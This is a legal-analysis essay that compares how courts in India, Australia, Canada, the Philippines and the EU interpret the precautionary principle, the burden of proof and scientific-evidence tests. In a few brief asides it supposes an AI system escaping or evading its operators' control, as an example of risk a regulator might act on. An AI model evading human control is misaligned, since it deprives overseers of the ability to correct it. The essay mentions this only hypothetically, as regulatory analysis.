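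The judges in *Vellore* dealt with the burden of proof only briefly. The Supreme Court of India explained it more fully in *A.P. Pollution Control Board v. Prof. M.V. Nayudu (Retd.)* (1999). In 1995 a company had bought land near Hyderabad for a factory to make castor oil derivatives. The site was within ten kilometres of two lakes that supplied the city's drinking water, and the state government had prohibited various kinds of development in that zone. One of the factory's by-products was spent nickel catalyst, and the state's pollution board regarded nickel as hazardous waste.

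The state government exempted the company from the ten-kilometre rule in July 1997, and the pollution board refused its consent the same month. On appeal, a retired judge sitting without technical experts overruled the board. He relied on affidavits about the factory's modern technology, including one from the chairman of the company's board, and concluded that the factory was "not a polluting industry".

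The Supreme Court quoted Principle 15 and reasoned that the limits of science had led to the precautionary principle, which had in turn led to a special burden of proof. Whoever wants to change the status quo must bear that burden, because the court considered it unfair to make people defending a less polluted state of affairs pay for the evidence. The developer has to show the absence of a "reasonable ecological or medical concern", and if the evidence is insufficient, the court must presume in favour of the environment. In the terms used above, the developer bears the burden of persuasion, backed by a presumption of harm.

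The second step does not follow from the first, because a rule that uncertainty is no excuse for delay does not settle who should lose when the uncertainty persists. To justify reversing the burden, the court relied mainly on academic articles. It also cited a report to the International Law Commission, according to which placing the burden on the proponent "may be appropriate" where there is an identifiable risk of serious or irreversible harm. The court stated the rule more firmly but with a vaguer trigger, risks that are "uncertain but non-negligible". It asked what a non-negligible risk is, then allocated the burden without answering.

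"Status quo" is also an awkward test. It works for a proposed factory, but the tanneries in *Vellore* were already operating, so closing them would have changed the status quo.

The Supreme Court referred the factory's case to a specialist environmental tribunal instead of deciding it by applying the new burden. It asked the tribunal how much the factory might pollute and whether it was likely to affect the lakes, and requested an opinion within three months. In a second judgment, in 2000, the court ruled against the factory. In the same year it declined to apply the reversed burden to the Narmada dam, reasoning that the effects of a dam, unlike those of a polluting industry, are largely known. That narrowed the rule somewhat, since a developer could now argue that the harm was foreseeable and manageable rather than uncertain.

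### New South Wales: two conditions first

Telstra, an Australian telephone company, wanted to put two antennas on the roof of a recreation club in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb with poor mobile reception. Residents feared the radiation, and Hornsby council refused permission against the advice of its officers. Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, which could decide the application afresh in the council's place (Bateman and Cashmere 2006, *Getting connected with the precautionary principle*).

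The planning statute required decision-makers to consider "the public interest". Justice Brian Preston held that this included the precautionary principle, which another state law from 1991 defined in nearly the same words as Rio. That law uses "should not" instead of "shall not" and omits "cost-effective". It also adds guidance that decisions should rest on careful evaluation to avoid serious damage "wherever practicable", and on "an assessment of the risk-weighted consequences of various options".

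In 1993 a judge of the same court had treated the principle as common-sense advice to be cautious. *Telstra Corporation v. Hornsby Shire Council* (2006) turned it into a procedure. *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle* (Preston, 2017), a lecture that defends the ruling, sets out this procedure paragraph by paragraph. The principle applies only if there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about that damage. Once both conditions hold, the burden shifts, and the decision-maker must assume that the threat is real unless the developer shows that it does not exist or is negligible.

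The burden did not shift in Telstra's case, although the judgment gives the most influential Australian account of how it does. A court-appointed expert and Telstra's own experts concluded that the antennas "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect". The objectors offered mostly non-expert evidence. Preston found no threat of serious or irreversible damage, so the precautionary principle did not apply, and he saw no logical basis for refusing permission.

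Preston narrowed the second condition. Read literally, "lack of full scientific certainty" is always present, because nobody is ever completely certain about an environmental threat. Preston thought this would make the condition meaningless, so he required "considerable scientific uncertainty" instead. The literal reading is harmless if the sentence only removes an excuse for delay. But the court also used the sentence to shift the burden of proof, which gave it a reason to narrow the condition, since otherwise every project with a potentially serious effect would be presumed harmful from the start.

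Preston also linked the two conditions, saying that the graver the damage a clause requires, the less uncertainty is needed to trigger it. His examples make more sense if graver damage instead lowers the evidence required. Under a clause about "serious or irreversible" damage, the threat may be highly uncertain, but under one about "potential adverse effects", the phrase used in the Cartagena Protocol, the decision-maker should be "highly certain" of the threat. On this reasoning, a court may require better evidence if a drafter lowers the harm threshold.

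Preston also read the word "scientific" as requiring "reasonable scientific plausibility", a standard he borrowed from the legal scholar Nicolas de Sadeleer. Speculation and intuition fail this test, but a purely theoretical risk can pass if it comes from a rigorous hypothesis that part of the scientific community supports, even a minority. By that standard, a warning that an AI system might escape its operators' control could count before any system had done so, if researchers had argued for it rigorously.

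Other Australian courts have read the first condition differently. A South Australian court took "threat" to mean likelihood or probability. The Supreme Court of Victoria held in 2010 that any risk that is not "far-fetched or fanciful" is enough, even if it is extremely unlikely. An opponent of a logging project who can show a one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping out a species could meet the condition in Victoria but might well fail in South Australia, even though the wording is materially the same.

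### Does the developer have to prove a negative?

The standard objection to reversing the burden of proof is that it requires proving a negative. No number of studies can establish that a product will never cause harm, and an opponent can always ask for another study. Preston reports that the legal scholar Jacqueline Peel made a version of this objection in 2007, arguing that the reversal seems to require developers to prove the absence of risk. Peel also thought it "overly stark" to assume that an uncertain harm is real.

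Neither court requires zero risk. Preston says directly that the developer need only show that the risk is negligible. The Indian standard implies something similar, because someone can dispel a *reasonable* concern without dispelling every concern.

Under *Telstra*, the burden shifts to the developer only where there is a serious threat and considerable scientific uncertainty about it. A developer with good evidence that the risk is negligible would normally have used it earlier, to show that one of these conditions was not met. A developer who bears the burden therefore usually lacks such evidence and will usually fail to discharge it.

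The better answer is that *Telstra* does not require refusal when the developer fails to meet the burden. The assumed damage is "only one input" in the decision. Social and economic factors can outweigh it, and the authority may approve the project with proportionate safeguards. A council that must assume a quarry will destroy a wetland could still allow the quarry with a buffer zone, or because the region badly needs the stone. This flexibility helps developers less when the assumed harm is to human life. A judge is very unlikely to approve a mast while assuming that it will make the neighbours seriously ill, and a regulator is even less likely to license an AI system while assuming that it will cause mass deaths.

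Peel proposed that decision-makers should instead assess the risk-weighted consequences of the alternatives. Preston replies that the principle is merely aspirational if nothing follows once it applies. Peel has the stronger case on the wording, because the 1991 law refers to "risk-weighted consequences", and a harm that decision-makers must treat as certain no longer has a risk weight.

Peel also argues that the two conditions leave too little room for precaution, and on this point the text supports Preston better. The clause begins "if there are threats of serious or irreversible" damage, and Preston points out that legislators who did not want that to be a condition would have to draft it differently. The conditions therefore have a good basis in the wording, which hardly explains the shift in the burden of proof.

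### The word "postponing"

In 2023 Australia's Full Federal Court took a much narrower view of the same sentence, which also appears in the federal environment statute. The case, *Friends of the Gelorup Corridor v. Minister for the Environment and Water*, concerned a ring road in Western Australia that would affect about 300 hectares, a third of it native vegetation. The official who approved the road had applied the precautionary principle to only one of the protected species at risk. A local group argued that the official should have considered the principle for the other species too.

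All three judges dismissed the challenge, but according to *A cautious approach to the precautionary principle* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Maddocks, two of them relied on a ground that departs from the usual Australian approach. The principle bars using uncertainty as a reason for "postponing" protective measures. Justices Jackson and Kennett reasoned that approving a road does not postpone anything, so the principle does not directly apply to an approval. An official must "take account of" the principle, but can do so by being aware of it and weighing the impacts consistently with it. The official need not analyze each species separately or assume that harm will occur.

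The third judge, Justice Feutrill, saw "no real difficulty" in applying the principle to approvals, since refusing a project can itself be a measure to prevent damage. He would have kept the *Telstra* approach of treating uncertain damage as certain. His reading serves the statute's purpose better, because a permit decision is usually the best opportunity to prevent the damage. But the majority's reading is also fair, because diplomats wrote the sentence for governments deciding whether to act, and legislators later put it in a law about whether to let others act. A drafter can avoid the problem by replacing "postponing measures" with words that expressly include granting a licence, refusing it and attaching conditions to it.

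### Canada: a principle without a burden

The Canadian case began in 1991, when Hudson, a town west of Montreal, passed a by-law that restricted pesticides to certain places and activities, in effect banning their purely cosmetic use. Two lawn-care companies charged under the by-law in 1992 argued that the town had no power to pass it. Their pesticides complied with federal law, and they held the necessary Quebec licences.

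In *114957 Canada Ltée (Spraytech, Société d'arrosage) v. Hudson (Town)* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a town's by-law limiting pesticide use. The decision rested on a Quebec statute that let towns make by-laws for "health and general welfare" in their territory. Four judges held that limiting allegedly harmful pesticides fell squarely within "health". They added that this reading was consistent with the precautionary principle in international law, using the Bergen definition. The other three judges reached the same result without relying on the principle.

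Precaution therefore supported a conclusion that the statute already justified. The town did not have to prove that the pesticides were harmful, but only because the question was whether the town had the power to act. The companies did not have to prove that the pesticides were safe. The majority cited both *Vellore* and *Nayudu* but adopted neither the Indian burden nor the presumption. The ruling slightly amplified precaution by making a general power over health easier to use against an unproven harm.

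Adkins, Griffiths and Parr, of the law firm Torys, read the ruling more broadly and thought it had arguably allowed municipalities to regulate other environmental matters, including some beyond a council's expertise. A witness before a parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, went further and said the case had incorporated precaution into Canadian law as a customary principle. That overstates a passage in which the majority used the principle to confirm an interpretation.

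Canada's legislators had meanwhile put the principle into statutes. The Canadian Environmental Protection Act, as enacted in 1999, required the federal government to apply the principle when administering the Act, and defined it with the Rio sentence, including the term "cost-effective". Labelle Eastaugh's *The Precautionary Principle as a Justification for Limiting Constitutional Rights* lists provisions in nine federal and provincial statutes as examples of the principle in environmental law. The 1999 wording made the Rio sentence binding on the government but, like the original, did not specify what a manufacturer must show.

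Labelle Eastaugh's article distinguishes versions of the principle by what the proponent must prove. In the weakest, uncertainty does not prevent the state from regulating. In the two strongest, the state must require the best available technology, or ban the activity, unless the proponent shows that there is no meaningful risk. *Spraytech* belongs with the weakest version, and *Nayudu* is close to the strongest. *Telstra* fits neither well, because it shifts the burden to the proponent, as the strong versions do, but does not fix what the state must do if the proponent fails to meet it.

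During the COVID-19 pandemic, Canadian courts often cited the precautionary principle when they upheld restrictions on constitutional rights. Governments must normally justify such restrictions, so the principle eased a burden on the state instead of placing one on a company. Labelle Eastaugh criticizes the courts' vague definitions and would allow only the weakest version of the principle in these cases, where it adds little because governments can already justify restrictions without scientific proof. The objection is a good one, because an argument for making a factory owner produce safety data does not support relieving a government of the need to explain why it closed churches.

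### The Philippines: the benefit of the doubt

The Philippine Supreme Court addressed the burden of proof in its 2010 Rules of Procedure for Environmental Cases. Rule 20 requires judges to apply the precautionary principle when there is no full scientific certainty about a causal link between human activity and an environmental effect, and to give the constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology the benefit of the doubt. In effect, this shifts the burden of persuasion, because the environmental claimant wins if the evidence leaves the judge undecided. The rules also define the principle more narrowly than Rio does, limiting it to scientifically plausible threats of "serious *and* irreversible" damage, where Rio has "serious *or* irreversible".

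The best-known test was a Philippine case about field trials of Bt eggplant, which carries a bacterial gene that protects it against an insect pest. Greenpeace and a farmers' network, Masipag, went to court in 2012 over trials run by researchers at the University of the Philippines Los Baños, and the Court of Appeals stopped the trials the following year. The Supreme Court agreed in December 2015, finding uncertainty together with the possibility of serious and irreversible harm. It permanently barred further trials, struck down the government's 2002 regulations on modified crops, and suspended new applications for such crops until the government replaced the regulations.

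In July 2016 the same court set aside its 2015 ruling and dismissed the case as moot because the trials had finished, the permits had expired, and the government had issued new regulations. The ruling lost its authority, although no court had rejected its reasoning on the precautionary principle.

The judges who stopped the trials applied an existing rule for resolving doubt, whereas the Indian court had to create one, so little of this was gradual reinterpretation. The order against the whole regulatory system went further than the text required, but it lasted less than eight months.

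The argument resumed over golden rice, a rice engineered to contain beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A. The government had approved it for commercial growing in 2021 and later approved Bt eggplant. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked both permits, citing conflicting scientific opinion on safety. It ordered the agencies and developers to stop commercial propagation until they submitted proof of safety and legal compliance.

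Golden rice shows a weakness in giving the benefit of the doubt to one side. Its supporters hope that it will reduce vitamin A deficiency, which can blind and kill children, so a ban may also harm health. Preston quotes the legal scholar Frank Cross as saying that advocates of precaution tend to assume that measures to protect health cannot damage it. Under *Telstra*, a court can weigh such benefits. Rule 20 gives ecology the benefit of the doubt, so a judge who applies it literally has little reason to ask what harm the ban might do. By its terms, the 2024 order lasts until the agencies and developers supply the required proof, unless the Supreme Court lifts it first.

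## An undefined principle: Article 191(2) of the EU treaty

Article 191(2) TFEU names the precautionary principle but does not define it, whereas the courts in India and Australia had a sentence about scientific certainty to interpret. The EU's courts and the European Commission developed the principle's meaning, mostly between 1998 and 2021. They extended it from the environment to human health and then to all EU policy, and added a test of evidence that limits its use.

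### British beef

On 20 March 1996, a British advisory committee announced that exposure to BSE, or mad cow disease, was "the most likely explanation" for a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease. A week later the Commission banned exports of British cattle, beef and products such as gelatin to other member states and to the rest of the world. The United Kingdom asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to annul the ban, and the National Farmers' Union challenged it separately.

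The EU's veterinary committee had concluded that the available data could not prove that BSE passed to humans. It was also unclear whether a cow could infect its calf, and without a tagging system nobody could be sure that a particular calf's mother was healthy. In May 1998 the Court upheld the ban in both cases. It ruled that when the existence or extent of a risk to human health is uncertain, the institutions may take protective measures without waiting "until the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent".

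Later judgments on precaution repeat this sentence, but the Court did not mention the precautionary principle in its 1998 reasoning. The judges supported the sentence with the treaty's article on the environment, which lists the protection of human health among its aims. In summarising that article, they cited preventive action but left out precaution, although the treaty named both. The ban had firmer support in EU directives, which let the Commission adopt "the necessary measures" against animal diseases likely to be a serious hazard, and elsewhere in the treaty, which made health protection part of the Union's other policies. The ban was also a temporary emergency measure that the Commission had committed to reviewing.

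The farmers' case contains an early hint of a limit. The Court reasoned that the March 1996 announcement justified new measures because a link between the two diseases "had ceased to be a theoretical hypothesis and had become a possibility". Four years later, a lower EU court turned a similar distinction into a rule.

### The Commission's conditions

In February 2000 the Commission published its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle*, explaining how it meant to use the principle. It left "decision-makers and ultimately the courts to flesh out the principle", and asserted that in practice the principle covered human, animal and plant health as well as the environment. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, endorsed the document's broad lines in a resolution (printed in Agence Europe).

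According to the Communication, an authority may invoke the principle once it has identified potentially dangerous effects and a scientific evaluation, "as complete as possible", cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Any measure must then meet five conditions. Suppose the Commission wants to ban a food colouring after two inconclusive studies in rats:

- Proportionality: the Commission must consider whether something milder, such as a lower permitted dose, would give the level of protection it has chosen.
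- Non-discrimination: it cannot ban the colouring only in imported sweets.
- Consistency: the ban should be comparable with measures on similar colourings for which the science is complete.
- Costs and benefits: it must compare acting with not acting. The comparison can include public acceptability, and health weighs more than economic considerations.
- Review: it must re-examine the ban as the science develops, although the ban may stay for as long as the evidence is inconclusive and the risk seems too high.

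The Commission described these conditions as general principles for managing any risk, so invoking precaution did not excuse an authority from the ordinary rules. The condition on costs and benefits follows the wording of what is now Article 191(3). One stated aim was to prevent governments from using precaution as "a disguised form of protectionism", such as a ban on only the imported sweets.

The Commission was much more cautious about shifting the burden of proof than India's Supreme Court was. According to EUR-Lex's summary of the Communication, consumers generally have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Where the law requires approval before sale, as it does for these products, the company must show that its product is safe. For other products, an authority may place the burden on the producer as a precautionary measure in a particular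 case, but the Commission refused to make that a general rule.

The Communication is a policy document meant to explain the precautionary principle, and the Commission wrote that it did not modify the treaty. But EU courts hold institutions to guidelines they publish for themselves. In 2018 the General Court annulled most of the EU's restrictions on the insecticide fipronil because the Commission had imposed them without the assessment of costs and benefits that the Communication called for.

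### Virginiamycin and the ban on hypothetical risk

The most detailed judicial account of the principle came from a dispute about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed in low doses to make animals grow faster. It belongs to a class called streptogramins, which doctors can also use to treat infections in people. Some scientists feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and that the resistance would pass to humans, leaving doctors with fewer effective drugs.

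Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed based on a report from its veterinary laboratory. In the report, the laboratory acknowledged that there was no acute threat to public health because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins. The Commission then consulted its expert advisers on feed, the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN). In July 1998 SCAN concluded that virginiamycin posed no "immediate risk to public health in Denmark" and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It said a full risk assessment would require data on how much resistance passed from livestock to people.

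A few days later Denmark submitted new evidence, from an experiment on live rats, that resistance could be transferred. SCAN replied only that the study "did not bring new information". In December 1998 the Council nevertheless banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed throughout the EU, as an interim measure open to reconsideration. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban.

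The Court of First Instance, a lower EU court renamed the General Court in 2009, rejected the challenge in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002). It held that the precautionary principle applies to measures protecting human health under the common agricultural policy. It also set a limit that is not in the treaty. A preventive measure cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The risk need not be proven, but the scientific data available at the time must adequately support it.

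The Court defined risk in terms of the probability of harm, and it gave two reasons for excluding hypothetical risks. First, nobody can prove that an antibiotic in feed will never cause harm, so a policy of "zero risk" would rule out every additive. Second, the law already required companies to obtain approval before selling additives, which was itself a precaution.

Under the judgment, scientific experts must first assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow, and their advice must meet standards of "excellence, independence and transparency". The political authority then decides how much risk society should accept. It may consider how severe, lasting or reversible the harm would be, but unlike Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, the Court did not require the harm to be serious or irreversible. If there is no time for a full assessment, the authority may act on a partial one.

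Pfizer's best argument was that the Council had overruled its own experts. The Court answered that SCAN only gave advice, and that its members had scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate. The institutions could therefore reach a different conclusion, as long as they gave reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". The Court found that the Council had drawn mainly on matters that SCAN had analysed. Since SCAN had explained that the evidence was incomplete, the two bodies disagreed mainly about what to do in the meantime.

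The rat study was more awkward for the Council. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002), a commentary in the *German Law Journal*, explains that the Court did not count SCAN's one-line response as a scientific opinion, because the committee gave no reasons and had not followed its own procedure. A second committee had discussed the study, but it was not independent because its members represented the member states. By the Court's own standards, the institutions therefore had no proper expert advice on an important piece of evidence for the ban. The Court excused them because of "exceptional circumstances", namely that they already knew enough from SCAN's earlier opinion, Denmark's data and Pfizer's comments to assess the study themselves.

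The Court was more lenient still in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), decided the same day. The institutions had banned another feed antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, without a SCAN opinion on it. According to the Court's press release, which Times Higher Education reprinted as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the institutions could rely on what scientists knew about similar antibiotics.

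In reviewing the ban on virginiamycin, the Court asked only whether the institutions had made a manifest error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded their discretion. It declined to decide whether they or Pfizer had the better science. Pfizer argued that Danish hospitals were treating the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics could replace the streptogramins, and that resistant bacteria threatened only patients with weak immune systems. The Court replied that resistance was a worldwide and "virtually irreversible" problem, that doctors need a choice of antibiotics, and that protecting vulnerable patients is a legitimate aim.

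Segnana approves of this combination of fairly strict procedure and light review of the final choice, because science alone cannot determine whether an uncertain risk is acceptable. Weimer and Pisani also emphasise that the Court left room for political discretion. The approach is sound in principle, but in *Pfizer* the Court announced a demanding rule about expert advice and then excused the Council from it. The rule mattered more in later cases, where companies could cite it.

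### The broadest definition, in a case the Commission lost

Less than three months after *Pfizer*, the same court gave the principle its widest scope in *Artegodan* (November 2002). The Commission had ordered member states to withdraw approval for several anti-obesity drugs, and the manufacturers sued. The Court of First Instance described precaution as "a general principle of Community law" that requires authorities to take appropriate measures against specific potential risks to public health, safety and the environment, and to put those interests before economic ones. It derived this principle from several treaty articles that call for a high level of protection in all the Union's policies.

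Yet the manufacturers won. The court held that the Commission had no power to order the withdrawals, and that they would have been unlawful even if it had. The Commission had kept the drugs on the market in 1996, and the data on their effects had not changed when it later ordered their withdrawal. The only change was a supposed new consensus among doctors that an obesity drug should work over the long term. The court held that withdrawal must be based on new data or information, and that a change of consensus was not enough.

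*Artegodan* also dealt with the burden of proof. A company must prove that a drug is safe and effective to get it approved, but while the approval lasts, the authority must justify withdrawing it. The authority doesn't have to settle the scientific question, but it needs "solid and convincing evidence" that reasonably raises doubts about the drug's safety or efficacy. In the terms used for the national courts, the Commission has to prove that there is a serious doubt but doesn't have to prove harm.

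The passage on the general principle has less authority than its fame suggests. It comes from the judgment's alternative reasoning, which the court did not need because it had already found that the Commission lacked the power to act. On the Commission's appeal, in *Case C-39/03 P* (2003), the Court of Justice upheld the annulment on the question of power alone and did not review the lower court's statements on precaution.

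### A standard formula for pesticides

The Court of Justice adopted a short version of the test in *Gowan Comércio Internacional e Serviços* (2010). The case concerned fenarimol, a fungicide suspected of disrupting hormones. According to InforMEA, a UN-backed database of environmental law, the scientific assessment had been favourable and the Commission had first proposed approving fenarimol without restrictions. The final directive allowed it only on certain crops, such as tomatoes and greenhouse cucumbers, and shortened the approval period.

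Under the *Gowan* formula, an authority must first identify the potentially negative effects on health, then comprehensively assess the risk using the most reliable data and the latest international research. If the studies are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise, but "real harm to public health" would still be likely if the risk became reality, the principle justifies restrictions that are objective and non-discriminatory. The Court upheld the restrictions on fenarimol and repeated the formula in later cases, including *Blaise* (2019), which ClientEarth describes in *Environmental activists access EU court by breaking the law*.

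The words about real harm add little. Taken literally, they require only that people would be hurt if the danger turned out to be real. Almost any danger worth discussing meets that test, and even a fear with no scientific support could. Unsupported fears therefore have to be filtered out in the two earlier steps, with the help of the rule against hypothetical risk.

*European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, criticises the Court for accepting the Commission's reliance on precaution without asking whether the Commission's analysis was sound. It concludes that *Gowan* leaves the Commission with "far too much discretion and far too little guidance". That complaint is reasonable in a case where the regulator tightened its position after a favourable assessment, but much of it concerns the standard of review. A court that looks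 only for manifest errors would have been almost as deferential if the treaty had defined the principle in detail.

In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides (clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam) that it considered a danger to bees. The manufacturers, Bayer and Syngenta, sued, and the General Court rejected their claims in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018). The court applied the evidence test from *Artegodan*, so the Commission had to produce solid and convincing evidence that raised reasonable doubts about whether the substances still met the conditions for approval. The Commission met this test, which it had failed to do for the obesity drugs. Bozzini and Stokes (2018), in *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*, call the ruling "a precautionary approach to evidence".

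The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in *Case C‑499/18 P* (2021). It restated the *Gowan* formula and held that nobody can demand an exhaustive risk assessment where the principle applies, because it applies when the science is uncertain. "Comprehensive" in the formula must therefore mean something like "as complete as the science permits", as in *Pfizer*.

The treaty put precaution under environmental policy, and the courts extended it to human health, the subject of *Gowan* and *Pfizer*. They now apply the evidence test they developed for health to environmental measures too. The neonicotinoid case was about bees, and the General Court has since adapted the formula to "actual damage to the environment" in a pesticide judgment that the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises in *Case Law*.

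### Did the missing definition cause the expansion?

Article 191(2) does not define the precautionary principle. The courts and the Commission have extended the principle far beyond environmental policy, but they have also limited it. This history only partly supports the common criticism that the principle's vagueness expands the power of regulators. The table compares the main additions by the courts and the Commission with the support that each had in the treaty.

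| Addition | Support in the treaty | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to human health | Health is an aim of environmental policy and part of other policies | Amplifies |
| Applies in all policy areas | Several articles require a high level of protection | Amplifies |
| No measures against purely hypothetical risks | None directly; environmental policy must take account of available scientific data | Narrows |
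| Scientific assessment as thorough as possible | The same reference to data, and the duty to protect health | Narrows |
| Examination of costs and benefits | Expressly required in environmental policy | Little change |

The principle's expansion into health did not depend on the missing definition. The 1998 judgments relied on the treaty's health provisions and never interpreted the word "precautionary". A definition copied from the Rio Declaration would have described the harm and the evidence, but would not necessarily have confined the principle to one policy area. The treaty already mentioned the principle only under environmental policy, and it still expanded into health.

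In *Pfizer*, the Court of First Instance used the treaty duty to ensure a high level of health protection both to widen the precautionary principle and to constrain it. The duty helped the court extend the principle to animal feed. The court also inferred from it that the institutions must use the best scientific information available, which became a condition that regulators had to meet.

A comparison with India gives a further reason to doubt that missing definitions were the main cause of expansion. India's Supreme Court quoted Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which addresses harm and certainty, and still added a reversed burden of proof. EU courts had no such text and declined to reverse the burden as a general rule. One would expect the opposite if missing definitions mattered most, although courts in India and the EU differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove much.

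The critics are right about the severity of harm. Article 191(2) does not limit precaution to "serious or irreversible" damage, so EU institutions may choose their own level of protection. A company therefore cannot object that the feared harm is too minor to count. Such a limit would probably not have helped Pfizer, since the Court considered antibiotic resistance virtually irreversible, but it might have given the makers of fenarimol an argument.

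Leaving the principle undefined had more effect on who would give it content than on how strict that content would be. EU legislators later wrote their own definition for food law, but in most other areas the courts' version still applies. Drafters who use an undefined term may therefore bring in a good deal of existing law. An EU statute on AI that merely invoked "the precautionary principle" would probably bring in the rule against acting on hypothetical risk and the requirement for a scientific assessment, whether or not legislators wanted them.

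### The uncertainty paradox

Marjolein van Asselt and Ellen Vos of Maastricht University argued in *The Precautionary Principle and the Uncertainty Paradox* (2006) that there is something incoherent about this evidence test. Precaution exists because, as everyone agrees, science cannot give decisive answers about uncertain risks. Yet authorities and courts keep turning to science for firm answers, including on whether a risk is uncertain enough, or real enough, for precaution to apply. Van Asselt and Vos's main example is *Pfizer*.

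The objection has some force against the wording of that judgment. The Court excluded conjecture "which has not been scientifically verified", but a verified risk would hardly need the precautionary principle. If one new feed additive has three worrying studies and another has never been studied, a regulator can restrict the first under *Pfizer* but may be unable to restrict the second, even though it knows less about it. Manufacturers would then have a reason not to commission studies.

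A court can ask for evidence that a harm is possible without asking how likely or how large it is. The Danish rat experiment supported the claim that resistance could be transferred. SCAN advised against a ban because the experiment did not measure how often this happened on farms or how many patients would suffer. The Council could therefore have scientific support for its concern while the risk remained uncertain. On this reading, the EU test is consistent, and "verified" was a poor word for what the rest of the judgment describes as adequate support.

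This reply resolves the contradiction but not the problem of the unstudied additive. EU law deals with that problem mainly through approval schemes, under which a company that has no data cannot sell its product. In *Pfizer*, the court relied on such a scheme when it rejected precaution against purely hypothetical risks. Where no approval scheme exists, the rule against hypothetical risk shields untested products from precautionary restrictions.

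The test also favours some kinds of evidence over others. Justice Preston accepted rigorous theory in *Telstra*, but the EU courts refer more often to data and studies, and they have not clearly decided whether a well-developed theory would be enough. A regulator seeking to restrict an AI system because it might evade human control would have a stronger case under *Pfizer* if a similar system had done so in a laboratory experiment, even if the experiment, like the one on rats, could not show how often this would happen outside the laboratory.

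## Permission, duty and specific legal tests in EU law

In *Pfizer*, *Gowan* and the neonicotinoid case, companies challenged restrictions on their products, and the EU institutions defended the restrictions by relying on the precautionary principle. Lawyers call this using the principle as a shield. Governments and campaigners have also tried to use it as a sword, to strike down decisions they consider too lax.

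The precautionary principle is much harder to use against an approval than in defence of a ban, because the challenger has to establish a duty and not just a permission. Suppose the studies of a fungicide are inconclusive. If the Commission bans the fungicide and the manufacturer sues, the Commission only has to show that the principle allowed the ban. If the Commission approves it and an environmental group sues, the group has to show that the principle ruled out the approval.

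EU law expresses the precautionary principle as both a duty and a permission. Article 191(2) TFEU says that environmental policy "shall be based on" the principle, but this duty applies to policy as a whole, and one lenient approval hardly proves that the whole policy lacks a precautionary basis. The courts' usual formula, which dates from the British beef cases, is that the institutions "may" take protective measures before the risks are fully apparent. Because this wording only permits action, an authority that chooses not to act does not break the rule.

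### The paraquat approval

In December 2003, the Commission added paraquat, a weedkiller that had been sold for decades, to the EU's list of authorised substances, although thirteen countries had banned it. Sweden, one of the thirteen, sued to annul the approval, with the support of Denmark, Austria and Finland. The Court of First Instance (2007) ruled in Sweden's favour.

Some of the Commission's mistakes were procedural. Scientists had studied a possible link between paraquat and Parkinson's disease, but the company applying for approval never raised the issue, and the Commission's reports did not assess the studies. The Commission nevertheless stated that there was no indication of toxicity to the nervous system. It also gave weight to a French study of workers' exposure that had not gone through the required assessment.

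The most damaging evidence on human health came from Guatemala, where one worker using paraquat under the proposed conditions was exposed to 118% of the acceptable level. The rules prohibited any exposure above that level. The evidence on animals was incomplete because the Commission had assessed the danger to hares for only one of the company's 14 proposed uses, and the danger to bird embryos for only one other. IEEP (2007), an environmental policy institute, reported that the court concluded the Commission had "exceeded the limits of its discretion".

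The precautionary principle contributed to this result. The court read the pesticide directive together with the principle, and held that solid evidence which "may reasonably raise doubts" about a substance's safety is in principle enough to refuse approval. This helped Sweden, because the court treated the French study's advice against spraying paraquat from a knapsack as a good reason for doubt, although it did not prove harm.

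The exposure limit probably contributed more. A result from one worker in one study is weak evidence, and the Commission could have dismissed it as an outlier if the directive had prohibited only "unacceptable" exposure. But the directive prohibited any exposure above a fixed level, so a single measurement above that level was enough.

### Blaise: a duty on the legislature

Twenty-one activists entered shops in Ariège, in southern France, in September 2016 and damaged cans of weedkiller containing glyphosate. Prosecutors charged them with damaging property, and the activists pleaded necessity and the precautionary principle. The French criminal court then asked the Court of Justice whether the EU's 2009 pesticide regulation was compatible with that principle.

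In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2019), usually called *Blaise*, the Court of Justice began by stating that EU legislators have "an obligation" to comply with the precautionary principle when they make rules on the sale of pesticides. The regulation at issue states that its provisions "are underpinned by the precautionary principle", but the Court held that this was not enough to establish compliance. Legislators had to create a system that gives the authorities sufficient information to assess the risks.

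The Court then made this duty hard to enforce by asking only whether legislators had made a manifest error, because they must balance several objectives and apply complex criteria. It found no such error.

The French court suspected that applicants could choose which ingredient to call the "active substance", that nobody had to assess the ingredients' combined effects, and that finished products were not tested for long-term toxicity. It was also concerned that manufacturers supplied the safety studies themselves and could keep their files confidential.

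The Court of Justice answered several of these doubts by reading the regulation strictly. For example, the regulation lists some long-term tests for active substances but none for finished products. The Court held that authorities must still verify that the applicant's evidence is sufficient to exclude long-term toxicity, and that "cursory tests" are not enough, because a product may be sold only if it has no "immediate or delayed harmful effect" on health. Authorities must also consider evidence that contradicts the applicant's studies, and must reject the application if the applicant has not proved its case. According to the Court, putting the burden of proof on applicants helps achieve compliance with the precautionary principle by ensuring that nobody presumes pesticides are harmless.

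The activists' challenge to the regulation failed, but the judgment gave later claimants a list of duties to enforce against the authorities that approve pesticides. Almost all of those duties are based on specific provisions of the regulation, and the precautionary principle gave the Court a reason to interpret those provisions strictly.

### Can courts enforce precaution?

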